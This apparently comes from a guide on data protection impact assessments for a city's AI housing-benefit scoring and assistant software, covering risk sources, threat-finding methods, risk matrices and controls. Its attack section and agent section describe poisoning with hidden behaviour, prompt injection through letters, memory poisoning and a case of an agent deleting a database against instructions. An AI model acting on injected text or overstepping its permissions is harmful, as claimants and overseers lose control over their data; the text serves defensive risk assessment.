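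Later judgments leave open whether a model's weights are personal data. In September 2025, the Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data can be personal data for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has reasonable means to identify the people. The case was not about AI, but its reasoning might mean that the same weights are personal data for a supplier that still has the old claims and not for a city that has no way to identify anyone. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled in a copyright case against OpenAI that a model's parameters contained song lyrics it could reproduce. The court did not interpret the GDPR, but its ruling makes it harder to argue that a model can never contain its training material.

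The city would be sensible to treat the language model as containing personal data until the supplier provides convincing tests showing that it does not. The GDPR would still apply to the city even if the model were anonymous, because a score for an identifiable claimant is that claimant's personal data. Under Opinion 28/2024, organisations that deploy someone else's model should also check, to an appropriate extent, whether the developer trained it unlawfully.

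### Threats from normal operation and threats from deviations

The EDPB template separates threats that exist when everything works as designed from those caused by errors, malfunctions and attacks. Only the second group involves a departure from the intended, compliant state.

Suppose the city compares claims with water meter readings to find claimants who haven't declared that a partner has moved in. The software correctly reports a flat where water use has doubled. The claimant's sister is staying there after an operation, and the claimant has to explain this to a caseworker. The city has intruded on two people's private lives even though nothing has failed, and it probably holds no file on the sister. If a bug mixes up two meters, or a caseworker uses the system to find a former partner, the threat comes from a deviation from the system's intended operation.

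A model's ordinary mistakes are harder to classify. If the city accepts a model that is right for 95% of claims, the 1,000 wrong scores it can expect among 20,000 claims are part of normal operation. If changes in the rental market raise the error rate to 8%, the additional 600 wrong scores are a deviation.

Human behaviour can fall under both headings. The staff handbook may require caseworkers to check every score, while the city allows them only two minutes per claim. A caseworker who approves scores without checking them breaks the rule, but the workload that encourages this is part of the design. The team can put both sources in the same row. Misclassifying a threat does little damage because the template combines both groups in one table.

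### What an information security analysis misses

Many organisations already analyse information security risks and may want to reuse that work for a DPIA, but CEN's cybersecurity draft shows the limits of doing so. It defines a cybersecurity risk as potential loss or disruption caused by an incident, and an incident as something that compromises, or could compromise, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the system or its assets. A note in the draft, based on an older security standard, links the risk to harm to an organisation.

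In the water meter example, only authorised staff see the readings, the readings are correct and the system is available. There is no incident, so a security analysis would record no risk. It would also leave out the three-week delay caused by closer checks. It would list long retention as a risk only because it gives a thief more to steal, even though old debts can also influence a caseworker's decision.

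The draft defines integrity as "accuracy and completeness", which might cover a wrong score, and a team could stretch its security analysis to include such errors. The analysis still wouldn't cover an accurate score that leads to an unjustified intrusion. The draft states that it doesn't replace requirements on data governance, human oversight or the protection of fundamental rights.

### The EDPS list of risks

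The EDPS describes 14 risks for EU institutions that build or buy AI systems, and it discusses data drift as a special case of one of them. Because it groups them by data protection principle, a team has to separate the source from the threat and work out who is affected. For the housing software, the most important entries could look like this:

| EDPS risk | Risk source | Threat | People affected |
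|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data quality | Staff labelled old claims wrongly | The model repeats the mistakes | Claimants whose cases resemble the mislabelled ones |
| Biased data | The sample contains few rural claims, or past decisions were unfair | The model works worse for some groups | Groups that are missing or were treated unfairly |
| Overfitting | The model is too complex for the amount of data | It fails on new claims or reproduces old ones | New claimants and people in the training data |
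| Algorithmic bias | The developer built in a false assumption | Scores are wrong in a systematic way | People who do not fit the assumption |
| Misread output | The screen shows a probability without explanation | A caseworker treats it as a fact | The claimant and their household |
| Inaccurate output | The language model generates plausible text | The assistant invents a debt | The person described, who may not be a claimant |
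| Data drift | Rents and jobs change after training | Errors become more frequent | People whose circumstances have changed |
| Disclosure of training data | The model has memorised records | An outsider learns something from its answers | Past claimants |
| Leaks through interfaces | Access rights are too broad, or a debugging function is still active | The interface returns more data than intended | Anyone whose data the interface can reach |
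| Incomplete erasure | Nobody can isolate one person's data in the model | The data remain after a deletion request | The person who made the request |

Overfitting means that a model has learned the details of its training data too closely. The developer should suspect overfitting if the scoring model is right for 99% of the claims in its training data but only 80% of new ones. The table lists two groups of victims because memorising old claims can make a model less accurate for new claimants and more likely to reveal information about past ones.

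The EDPS illustrates misread output with a diagnostic tool that produces a score between 0 and 1. A doctor who sees 0.8 may conclude that the patient definitely has the disease. A city caseworker could make the same mistake with a score for the probability that a claim contains an error. If the scores are well calibrated, 20 of every 100 claims scored at 0.8 contain no error, and a caseworker who treats the score as proof would wrongly accuse those 20 claimants.

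Algorithmic bias can arise even when the training data are good. The EDPS cites COMPAS, a tool used in US courts to predict reoffending, which was biased against African American defendants. One cause was a false assumption that some characteristics had a linear relationship with the prediction. The housing software could be biased in a similar way if its developer assumed that each change of address makes a claim more suspicious, because people who have fled violence may move several times in a year.

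The five remaining risks are an uninterpretable system, unclear information from the provider, indiscriminate data collection, breaches of stored data, and failure to identify all the data about a person. The first two harm nobody directly, so the city should record them as sources of undetected wrong scores. If it recorded them as threats, there would be no victim whose harm it could rate.

The AI Act can also be used to draw up a second list of risk sources. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements, which four raters classified. Only 27 directly addressed risk sources specific to AI. Article 9 requires risk identification, but all 18 of its requirements concerned the provider's process, so it names no such sources. The researchers derived 40 sources from the text as a whole.

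Each list has gaps. Schnitzer and colleagues include a missing stop function, oversight staff without the necessary skills, and feedback loops in which a system's output reinforces its own bias. None of these is a separate risk on the EDPS list. The requirements do not explicitly mention distribution shift, a broader term for changes such as data drift. Schnitzer and colleagues describe their 40 sources as a minimum. The study's raters were all AI engineers or researchers from the same institution, and they agreed least on the category from which the list comes, so lawyers might produce a somewhat different list.

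### What attackers can achieve

For a risk register, the effect of an attack on people matters more than its technique. CEN's draft covers these main groups:

- **Data poisoning** makes a model learn something false from manipulated data. Claimants from one district might then get lower scores.
- **Model poisoning** alters the model itself or a ready-made component, and can add hidden behaviour that appears only in certain cases.
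- **Evasion** produces a wrong result for a particular input, such as a good score for a fraudulent claim. Honest claimants may suffer later if the city responds with stricter checks.
- **Confidentiality attacks** can reveal whether a person was in the training data, reconstruct information about them or copy the model. Merely learning that someone once claimed housing benefit could be enough to embarrass them at work.
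- **Prompt injection** makes a language model follow an outsider's instructions, contrary to its intended use.

The harm to people can differ greatly from the harm to the company. If a competitor copies the 12-weight scoring formula, the supplier may lose a valuable product while claimants notice nothing. If an outsider extracts one letter about domestic violence from the assistant, the supplier's loss may be small, but the letter's author could be in danger.

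### AI agents that act through other software

An AI agent works towards a goal in several steps and can use other software. Suppose the city upgrades its assistant so that it can read incoming letters, request missing documents, change entries in a claim and send emails. Until now, a wrong answer could affect someone only if a caseworker missed the error, but the upgraded assistant could change a claim or send an email based on its own error before a caseworker sees it.

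This can happen without an attacker. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database although he had told it to make no changes. The city's agent could similarly close a claim because it misread a letter, then email the landlord before anybody noticed. The threat column should therefore describe the action as well as the wrong answer.

An agent also reads text written by outsiders, which may contain instructions. CEN calls this indirect prompt injection, since the instructions come from a document or web page instead of the user. In the housing office, a manipulated letter might cause the agent to send one claimant's file to another person. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this type in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. A single email could have caused the assistant to leak internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft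 fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published a catalogue of threats to AI agents in February 2025. It includes false information planted in an agent's memory, misuse of its tools, and excessive access rights. False information in memory is a particular problem for the register, because one manipulated letter could influence hundreds of later claims from people unconnected to its sender.

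Agents also make the system boundary less stable. A team can list every interface of the scoring model in advance, but an agent may choose among dozens of tools while it works. The team can instead base the boundary on the agent's permissions and record whether each tool lets it read, change, delete or send something. If the agent is allowed to search the web, the outside text it can read belongs in the analysis, even though the city doesn't control that text.

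Some threats from AI agents arise even when nothing fails. An agent told to "resolve the claim" and given access to every municipal database might collect school and library records that no caseworker would have requested. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that the draft risk management standard deserves particular attention from agent providers because its continuous process has to cover fundamental rights. The CEN-CENELEC definition of foreseeable misuse also includes interaction with other AI systems, so a provider would have to consider what happens when a landlord's agent negotiates with the city's agent and both rely on the same invented rent arrears.

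### Searching systematically

A list of known risks is a good start, but the team also needs a way to find threats that are not on it. The team can simply go through the nine phases of the life cycle and ask, for each, what enters the system, who makes decisions, what could fail, and who could be harmed even if nothing fails. In the retirement phase, for example, the team may notice that the supplier will keep the assistant's logs after the city switches it off.

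A threat often appears in a later phase than its source. The EDPS assigns the disclosure of training data to operation and later phases, yet one measure it suggests is collecting less training data. It does not list development among the phases for overfitting, although the developer trains the model in that phase. The team should therefore trace each threat back to its cause and not rely on phase labels alone.

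LINDDUN, a method from the Belgian university KU Leuven, concentrates on privacy. A team using it draws a diagram of the data flows and checks each part for seven types of threat: linking, identifying, non-repudiation, detecting, data disclosure, unawareness and unintervenability, and non-compliance. Unintervenability means that people can't influence what happens to their data. As an example of linking, someone who connects several individually harmless questions in the assistant's logs might discover that a claimant is planning to leave a violent partner.

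STRIDE, which Microsoft engineers developed in 1999, uses a similar diagram but covers six types of security threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue from the US non-profit MITRE, lists attackers' goals and techniques specific to AI, with case studies from real incidents and research.

Security and privacy methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same feature. Under STRIDE, a security method, it is a problem if a caseworker can deny having opened a file, and a detailed log solves it. Under LINDDUN, a privacy method, a log can be a problem if it proves something that a claimant has good reason to deny, such as having reported their landlord. A team that uses only one method will see only one of these problems.

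There is little evidence on how many threats these methods find. In a 2015 study by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 57 master's students applied STRIDE to a software system. Most of the threats they listed were valid, but they overlooked more than half of those they should have found. Experienced staff might do better, but the result suggests that a list of plausible threats is poor evidence that the search was complete, and that two people should search separately before they compare results.

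People affected by the system can tell the city things that no diagram shows, such as the speed of local evictions mentioned earlier. If they can't take part, the city can ask advocacy groups, ombudspersons or other representatives, whom CEN-CENELEC calls proxies. But people can't report problems they can't see, such as a higher error rate for their group. The draft standard treats perceptions as relevant but not decisive, because covert surveillance interferes with privacy even if its target never notices.

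The EDPB template records people's views in Section 5, after the risk analysis in Section 4. A city that works through the form in order would ask claimants to comment on a finished list of risks, when they could have helped to write it.

| Way of searching | Likely to find in the housing software | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Life-cycle walk | Gaps in old claims, drift, logs left after retirement | Attacks unknown to the team |
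| LINDDUN | Revealing combinations of data, claimants who don't know about the score | Wrong scores and delays, unless the team adds them under non-compliance |
| STRIDE | Stolen logins, altered files, outages | Harm without a security failure |
| MITRE ATLAS | Manipulated training data, extraction of records, prompt injection | Harm without an attacker, and attacks nobody has documented |
| Consultation | Evictions after short delays, effects on partners and children | Technical flaws that people cannot notice |

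A city with little time could combine the life-cycle walk with consultation, and ask its security staff to check the result against ATLAS. It would then have to remove duplicates. "Information disclosure" from STRIDE, "data disclosure" from LINDDUN and "disclosure of training data" from the EDPS may all describe the same leaked letter, so they need only one row.

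## Rating likelihood and severity

The city's register now lists threats, their sources and the people they could harm. The team has to rate each entry's likelihood and severity to decide which to deal with first, and the city would have to consult the data protection authority if a residual risk were high.

### Likelihood of what, over what period and for whom

A likelihood needs an event, a period and a population. If the team leaves one of them unstated, two careful people can rate the same risk differently without either making a mistake.

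The likelihood being rated may be that of the threat or that of the harm. The EDPB template uses the likelihood that the threat will materialise, whereas the AI Act defines risk by the probability of harm. Suppose 5% of claims get a wrongly low score, and caseworkers refuse the benefit in a fifth of those cases. The likelihood is then 5% for the threat and 1% for the harm. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024), which tells national authorities how to assess dangerous consumer products, deals with this by splitting the path to harm into three to five steps. The authority estimates a probability for each step and multiplies them. The result is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

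A likelihood rating depends on the period it covers because small chances add up. If the chance of a leak from the city's bank records is 2% a year, the chance of at least one leak in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. On a scale where "high" starts at 10%, the same risk is low over one year and high over ten. The product-safety regulation uses the product's whole foreseeable lifetime.

The population can make an even bigger difference. Suppose the assistant reveals a stranger's letter in one of every 10,000 claims it handles. The likelihood is 0.01% for a single claim, but a city with 20,000 claims a year should expect two cases a year and has about an 86% chance of at least one. A team will therefore choose the lowest level if it thinks of one claimant and the highest if it thinks of the whole office.

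The team can avoid all three problems by writing the full statement next to the rating, such as "in one year, the share of 20,000 claims in which a wrong score leads to a wrongful refusal".

### What makes a harm severe

Severity depends on how deeply the harm affects someone's life, whether it can be undone, how many people suffer it and how vulnerable they are. The European Commission regulation sorts harm into four levels, mainly by reversibility. It was written for products, but its wording for harms other than injuries also suits the housing software:

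| Level | Test in the product-safety regulation | Example from the housing office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually fully reversible in a short time without a specialist | A payment arrives two days late |
| 2 | Reversible within a certain period, but needs a specialist | After a three-week delay, a debt adviser negotiates with the landlord |
| 3 | Irreversible unless specialists make a significant effort | A lawyer has to overturn a wrongful refusal in court |
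| 4 | Large and irreversible in several aspects | A family loses its home and the children change schools |

The number of people affected is better kept in a separate column from the depth of harm to each person. If both go into one scale, the team has to decide how many late payments are as bad as one lost home, usually without noticing. The EDPB's modulating factors include vulnerability and the number of people. If a team raises the severity because 5,000 people are affected and then multiplies the result by 5,000, it counts them twice.

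Vulnerability often changes likelihood as well as severity. A household with savings can survive a missed payment of €600, while one without may be evicted. There may be no typical claimant, so the team should estimate the chance of eviction separately for households without savings.

### The EDPS matrix

The EDPS guidance combines the two estimates in this grid, which the school used to plan its trip to the lake:

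| Likelihood | Very limited severity | Limited severity | Significant severity | Very significant severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Low | Low | Medium | Very high |
| Low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
| High | Low | High | Very high | Very high |
| Very high | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

The text of the guidance names five levels for both likelihood and impact: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Its grid has only four of each, with partly different names and no row for a "medium" likelihood. The EDPS leaves it to the organisation to define the levels, so a team can choose four or five, as long as it uses the same ones throughout.

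The guidance also gives the formula "Risk = Likelihood x Impact", but the grid doesn't follow it. If we number the rows and columns from 1 to 4, a very likely event with very limited severity (4 × 1) and an unlikely event with very significant severity (1 × 4) both score 4, yet the grid rates the first "medium" and the second "very high". Giving extra weight to extreme severity is defensible, but it is a value judgement.

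Other official grids rate risks differently. In the earlier example, closer checks delayed payment for 900 of 20,000 claims, or 4.5%. If "low" means 1 to 10% and the delay counts as the second level of severity, this risk is "medium" on the EDPS grid. On the grid in the Commission's product-safety regulation, a level 2 harm with a probability of 4.5% is "serious", the highest category. That regulation doesn't apply to a DPIA, but the comparison shows how much a rating depends on the grid.

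### Why labels cannot be multiplied

The numbers from 1 to 4 on such a scale are ordinal, which means they only give an order. Severity level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Suppose likelihood and severity are each rated from 1 to 4. Risk X has likelihood 2 and severity 2, and risk Y has likelihood 3 and severity 1. Multiplying gives 4 for X and 3 for Y, so X seems worse. Renumbering the four levels as 1, 2, 5 and 10 preserves their order. X still scores 2 × 2 = 4, but Y now scores 5 × 1 = 5 and ranks as the worse risk, even though neither risk has changed.

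Averaging can hide high scores. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a report by outside experts that the EDPB published but did not adopt as an official position, scores the probability of a risk from 1 to 4 on seven criteria and takes the mean. A system that scores 4 for biased data, 4 for frequent failures of similar systems and 1 for everything else averages about 1.9, which counts as "low". For severity, the report avoids this problem by treating most criteria as "stoppers". A 4 on any of these sets the severity rating to 4.

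Multiplication is fine for real quantities. A 10% chance that 200 people lose a payment gives an expected 20 people.

### A matrix that ranks two risks the wrong way round

A matrix can also mislead a team that never multiplies labels. For example, a team might rate likelihood as "low" from 1 to 10% a year and "high" from 10 to 50%, and severity as "limited" if an event harms 100 to 1,000 people, all equally. Neither the law nor the EDPS prescribes these bands.

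| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 11%, so "high" | 9%, so "low" |
| People harmed if it happens | 110, so "limited" | 900, so "limited" |
| Rating on the EDPS grid | High | Medium |
| Expected number harmed per year | 0.11 × 110 ≈ 12 | 0.09 × 900 = 81 |

A city with money for only one repair would choose A, although B is expected to harm almost seven times as many people. This happens because the likelihoods fall in different bands despite being only two percentage points apart, while the numbers of people fall in the same band despite differing by a factor of eight.

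The matrix can put any two risks with between 10 and 100 expected victims in the wrong order, because the "low" and "limited" cell covers 1 (1% × 100) to 100 (10% × 1,000) and the "high" and "limited" cell covers 10 to 500. Moving the likelihood boundary to 12% would put A and B in the same cell, but the matrix would then give 12 expected victims the same rating as 81.

An expected number of victims also leaves out how the harm is spread over the years. Risk B would harm nobody in 91 years out of 100, and the city may have reasons to fear one year with 900 victims more than a smaller number every year.

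### Cox's critique

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made the general case against these grids in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. It can give the same rating to risks of very different size, which Cox calls range compression, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher, as with A and B.

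Cox also argued that a matrix can be "worse than useless" if severe events are rare and mild ones frequent. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains the argument with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 with a boundary at 0.5, and the frequency of each risk is 0.75 minus its severity. A risk with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35. Both are below the boundary, so the matrix rates the risk "low", and the product of severity and frequency is 0.14. A risk with severity 0.7 has frequency 0.05. Its severity is above the boundary, so the matrix rates it "medium", but the product is only 0.035. Under these assumptions every "medium" risk is smaller than every "low" one, so ranking them at random would be more accurate than using the matrix.

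This pattern is common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst events. In the housing office's case, late payments are frequent, but people rarely lose their homes.

A matrix also leaves out what each repair would cost and achieve, so Cox concluded that its categories cannot be the basis for dividing a budget. And nobody can objectively assign one severity to an event with uncertain consequences. A wrong score may cause a short delay or make a family lose its home, so one colleague may rate the usual outcome while another rates the worst. The Commission's product-safety regulation avoids this problem by having authorities rate each outcome separately and use the highest resulting risk level.

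### What defenders of the matrix reply

Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The frequent infections were indeed mostly the mild ones, with a rank correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, even though each level on the researchers' scales was ten times the previous one. But no infection rated "low" posed a greater risk than one rated "medium". The researchers only got such a reversal after adding invented data points that fitted the trend. They concluded that organisations should keep the matrix but use it to inform decisions rather than make them. The test is a fairly weak defence of the matrix, since none of the real infections was rated above "medium".

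A lack of data is also a weaker reason to use a matrix than it seems, though *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) lists it among the reasons for the matrix's popularity. A team that can place a likelihood between 1 and 10% already has a range it could write in the register. If it can't tell whether the likelihood is 1% or 40%, it can't choose a row either.

Defenders also value the matrix as a way to explain risks to managers. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested this in two randomised online experiments with 2,699 people in total. A matrix was not always better than a short text. People understood the matrix better when its labels showed how fast the levels grew, for example 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

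The best reply to Cox may be that a matrix need not measure expected harm. A city can decide to give one lost home more weight than an expected-harm calculation would, and the last column of the EDPS grid reflects that kind of priority. This doesn't justify the ranking of A and B, though, because everyone in that example suffers the same harm. A reasonable compromise is to estimate first, record the numbers, and use the grid only to display the result.

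### How far assessors disagree

The results of a matrix also depend on who fills it in. Ball and Watt (2013), in *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, studied hazards in public leisure activities and found that different assessors may give the same hazard vastly different ratings, even after long reflection.

Raters also disagree about AI harms. For *Farsight* (2024), seven raters judged 895 possible harms of AI applications, with three raters for each harm. They used a four-point scale to state how far they agreed that the harm was likely and that it was severe. Their average weighted kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 means that raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 means that they always agree.

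Expertise and training may not be enough to make ratings consistent. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about mental health. They had a written description of every rating level and practised together for 90 minutes, but differences between the answers accounted for only about 16% of the variation in their likelihood ratings and 19% in their severity ratings. The rest came from the raters and from measurement error. The psychiatrists disagreed more about suicide and self-harm than about milder topics such as attention disorders. In interviews, each explained a coherent approach. One, for example, looked mainly for direct harm, while another asked whether the answer would lead the person to seek help.

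The psychiatrists also gave almost interchangeable ratings for likelihood and severity, with a correlation of 0.91. They seem to have based both ratings on one overall impression of danger. A team that does the same and then combines the ratings in a matrix counts one judgement twice.

Two studies found much better agreement on more technical questions. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors rated the strength of 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They chose the same level for 60% and were at most one level apart for 96.7%. Most disagreements concerned controls that were described in writing but had left no evidence to inspect. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people rated threats to a payment system for AI agents. They answered 21 narrower questions about each threat instead of choosing a severity level, and the researchers calculated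 the level from the answers. The result matched the original assessor's level in 111 of 120 cases.

These figures are not directly comparable, because percentages of agreement don't correct for chance and the studies covered different subjects. They suggest that people agree more on specific questions with checkable answers than on how severe something is. However, agreement doesn't show that ratings are accurate, since raters can all make the same mistake.

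### Starting from error rates

Testing a machine learning system often gives a better estimate of likelihood than discussing it. Suppose the city checks the software on 400 of its own past claims and finds 20 wrongly low scores, a rate of 5%. At 20,000 claims a year, that would mean about 1,000 wrongly low scores. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.3% to 7.6% (a 95% confidence interval), or about 650 to 1,500 claims a year.

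The team can then follow the wrong scores to the harm and give a range for every step:

| Step | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share with a wrongly low score | 3.3% | 5% | 7.6% |
| Share of those that the caseworker refuses | 30% | 45% | 60% |
| Share of refusals that no appeal corrects in time | 10% | 20% | 30% |
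| Households that go without the benefit | About 20 | 90 | About 270 |

The range from 20 to 270 is wide, but it's more useful than the word "medium". The estimate for appeals varies by a factor of three, more than any other, so the city could narrow the range most by checking how last year's appeals ended. The two ends are rather extreme, since they assume that every step goes well or every step goes badly. A Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value from each range thousands of times, would show how probable the ends are.

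The team should repeat the calculation for groups that may fare worse. If 40 of the 400 test claims came from people with irregular incomes and 6 of those scores were wrong, the error rate for this group is 15%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 7% to 29%, so the city needs a larger sample before relying on this estimate.

A test that finds no errors does not prove that there are none. If 300 test claims contain no leak, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 200 of 20,000 claims. This matters for scales like the one in *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations*, which defines "unlikely" as having no evidence that the risk has ever materialised, because an untested system would meet that definition.

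Staff experience can supplement a small test. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which formally combine expert judgement with new data. Suppose caseworkers expected 10% of scores to be wrong, and the team gives this view the same weight as 100 checked claims. If a test of 400 claims finds 20 errors, the combined estimate is (10 + 20) / (100 + 400), or 6%. The weight of 100 is also a judgement, but colleagues can see and challenge it.

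### Quantifying the risks of advanced AI

Researchers are applying similar techniques to the most capable general-purpose models. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start with a scenario, such as a criminal group attacking a company. Assuming the attackers have no help from AI, they estimate how often such attacks begin, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage follows. Experts then estimate how a model with a given score on a technical test would change these numbers. A simulation combines the estimates into a statement such as "an X% chance of more than $Y damage a year". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to cyberattacks, using estimates with confidence intervals from nine security experts.

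Murray and colleagues note that there is little data on harm caused by AI with which to check the method's results, and that one risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Numbers from such a model can look more certain than they are, but they have an advantage over a forecast that damage will increase "significantly", because later events can prove a number wrong.

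The city doesn't need anything this elaborate. It can use the most valuable parts, the separate steps and the ranges, in a spreadsheet.

### Written anchors and two independent ratings

If the team still wants levels, each one needs an anchor, a written description specific enough for a colleague to apply. *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* defines a "very high" probability as "High probability of an event occurring", which is too vague to apply. The names of the levels matter too. Jensen and Hansen had 84 students place common words for likelihood and severity on a 100-point scale to help designers choose suitable names. Adding a number to each name leaves less room for interpretation. The UK's National Risk Register defines its lowest likelihood level as less than 1 in 500 and its highest as more than 125 in 500.

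It helps to translate the bands into people:

| Likelihood | Share of claims in a year | Out of 20,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | Below 1% | Fewer than 200 |
| Low | 1 to 10% | 200 to 2,000 |
| High | 10 to 50% | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| Very high | Above 50% | More than 10,000 |

As the last column shows, the city would have to rate wrongful loss of benefit "unlikely" even if it happened to 190 families a year. Bands that suit a one-off event, such as a break-in, are too coarse for an error that recurs across a large population. The product-safety regulation has eight bands, which go down to one in a million. The city could add lower bands or record the number of people directly.

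Two people should rate each risk separately before they discuss it, because the second person to speak often shifts their rating towards the first person's. The procedure Murray and colleagues use with their experts also suits a small team. Each person makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the differences, each person may revise their estimate, and then someone combines the results. Each estimate includes the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and the person's confidence that the true value lies within that range.

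When raters disagree, they should establish whether they disagree about the facts or about how severe the harm is. If one caseworker thinks 10% of refusals go uncorrected and another thinks 30%, they can check the files. If they agree on the facts but one rates an intrusive home visit "limited" and the other "very significant", more data will not help. Averaging the ratings would produce "significant", which neither believes. The team should record both ratings with the reasons and leave the choice to the official who approves the DPIA.

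### When there is no frequency

Sometimes the team can't find a defensible number for likelihood. The upgraded assistant that edits claims and sends emails is new to the city, so there are no past cases to count. The team can look at incidents with similar tools, run a pilot in which staff approve every action, or calculate how many claims the assistant could change before anybody noticed. If that gives no usable range, the team should enter "unknown" in the register instead of "low". It should also record what it searched for, what evidence would settle the question, who will collect it and by when. The team can still rate the severity, and this may be enough for a decision, since a severe enough harm can make even a rare risk unacceptable.

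Last year's count of attacks is little help in predicting next year's, because an attacker who reads about a weakness in the assistant may try it the next day. It is more informative to record how much skill and access an attack requires, and whether testers succeeded at it.

Harm to someone's dignity has no unit of severity, even when its frequency is known exactly. If the city questions every claimant whose water use has doubled about who sleeps in the flat, the likelihood of intrusion for those claimants is 100%, but the team can't measure how humiliating the interviews are. It should describe what happens to people, how many experience it, which right it affects, whether an apology or correction can undo it, and what claimants themselves say about it. The team should then choose a severity level and record it in the register as a reasoned judgement.

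Some harms also don't appear in the city's data. If people entitled to housing benefit stop applying because they don't want software to examine their bank records, the city has no case to record. The error rate could even improve as a result. The city could compare the number of applications before and after the launch and ask advice centres what they hear. Until it has done so, a lack of complaints is no reason to rate this risk as low.

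## Existing controls, added mitigations and the risk that remains

The estimate that 90 households a year wrongly go without housing benefit already assumes that caseworkers overrule more than half of the wrongly low scores and that appeals correct four in five wrongful refusals in time. If either safeguard works less well than the city believes, the estimate is too low.

Risk managers call such safeguards controls. ISO 31000 defines a control as a "measure that maintains and/or modifies risk", as the EDPS notes. In a register of harms, a control is anything that makes a harm less likely or less severe. It can be technical (a filter on the assistant's answers), organisational (a second caseworker) or legal (a contract that forbids the supplier from keeping the logs). A mitigation is a control that the organisation adds because its analysis found a risk too high, so the same filter may be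 an existing control in one city and a mitigation in another.

### Planned, partly in place or working

Suppose the city wants an appeals desk that decides each appeal before the claimant's next rent is due. Under the EDPB's definitions, the desk is "planned" while it exists only as an intention or a design. It is "partially implemented" if it operates but lacks something important, such as staff who can take appeals by phone. It is "implemented" only when there is evidence, such as recent files, that it decides appeals in time.

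Because a DPIA comes before the processing, many controls for a new system will still be plans when the city writes the DPIA. The city may rate the risk as if these controls worked and then never build them. The EDPB template does little to prevent this because it records the status of each measure and the risk ratings in separate sets of tables. A desk that is only planned can therefore lower a rating as much as one that has run for years. The city can add a status column to its own register.

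The EDPB's *Data breach* reports that the French authority CNIL fined the national employment agency, France Travail, €5 million in January 2026. Hackers had hijacked the accounts of advisers at partner organisations and reached the data of everyone registered over the past 20 years. The login procedure was too weak, the logging was inadequate, and advisers could open the records of people they were not supporting. France Travail had identified most of the appropriate measures in its impact assessments before the processing began but had not put them in place. The CNIL took this into account when it set the penalty.

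Written rules, such as a ban on caseworkers opening files they do not need, can mislead a team in the same way. Until someone has checked the access log, the team should rate the risk as if the rule had no effect, or record how much effect it assumes and why.

### Two meanings of "inherent risk"

Risk managers usually use "inherent risk" to mean the risk without any controls, but the EDPB's definition already takes into account the measures planned from the start. "Baseline risk" is a clearer name for what the EDPB describes.

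The two meanings can produce different ratings for the same software. Suppose the city rates wrongful loss of benefit as "significant" and uses the likelihood bands from the previous section with the EDPS grid. It then adds a mitigation that hides the score until the caseworker has read the file and recorded a provisional decision. The city expects this to reduce the share of wrong scores that lead to a refusal from 45% to 30%.

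| What the rating counts | Households harmed per year | Share of 20,000 claims | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 1,000 | 5% | High |
| Caseworker review and fast appeals (baseline) | 1,000 × 45% × 20% = 90 | 0.45% | Medium |
| Caseworker review only, because the appeals desk never opened | 1,000 × 45% = 450 | 2.25% | High |
| Review, appeals and the hidden score (residual) | 1,000 × 30% × 20% = 60 | 0.3% | Medium |

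A reader who sees only "inherent risk: medium" cannot tell whether the software is fairly safe or whether two controls are reducing a high risk to medium. The third row shows what happens if one of those controls is documented but not carried out. In the last row, the mitigation spares 30 households a year without changing the rating.

The figure without controls shows how much depends on them, but it is hard to define. Claimants may have a legal right to appeal whatever the city does, so it isn't clear whether the "no controls" case should still include ordinary appeals. The baseline describes what the city intends to run. The city can record both figures if it labels them.

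Confusing the two can also make a team count the same control twice. A colleague who mistakes the baseline of 90 for a figure without controls would apply the review and the appeals again and arrive at about 8 households. The EDPB's explainer could lead to a similar mistake. It lists design choices and measures among the "modulating factors" that may lower a rating, although the first rating already reflects the planned measures.

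The DPIA should therefore state next to each rating which controls were taken into account. If any of those controls are only planned, the city can make completing them a condition of approval in Section 6 of the template.

### The order of measures in Article 9(5)

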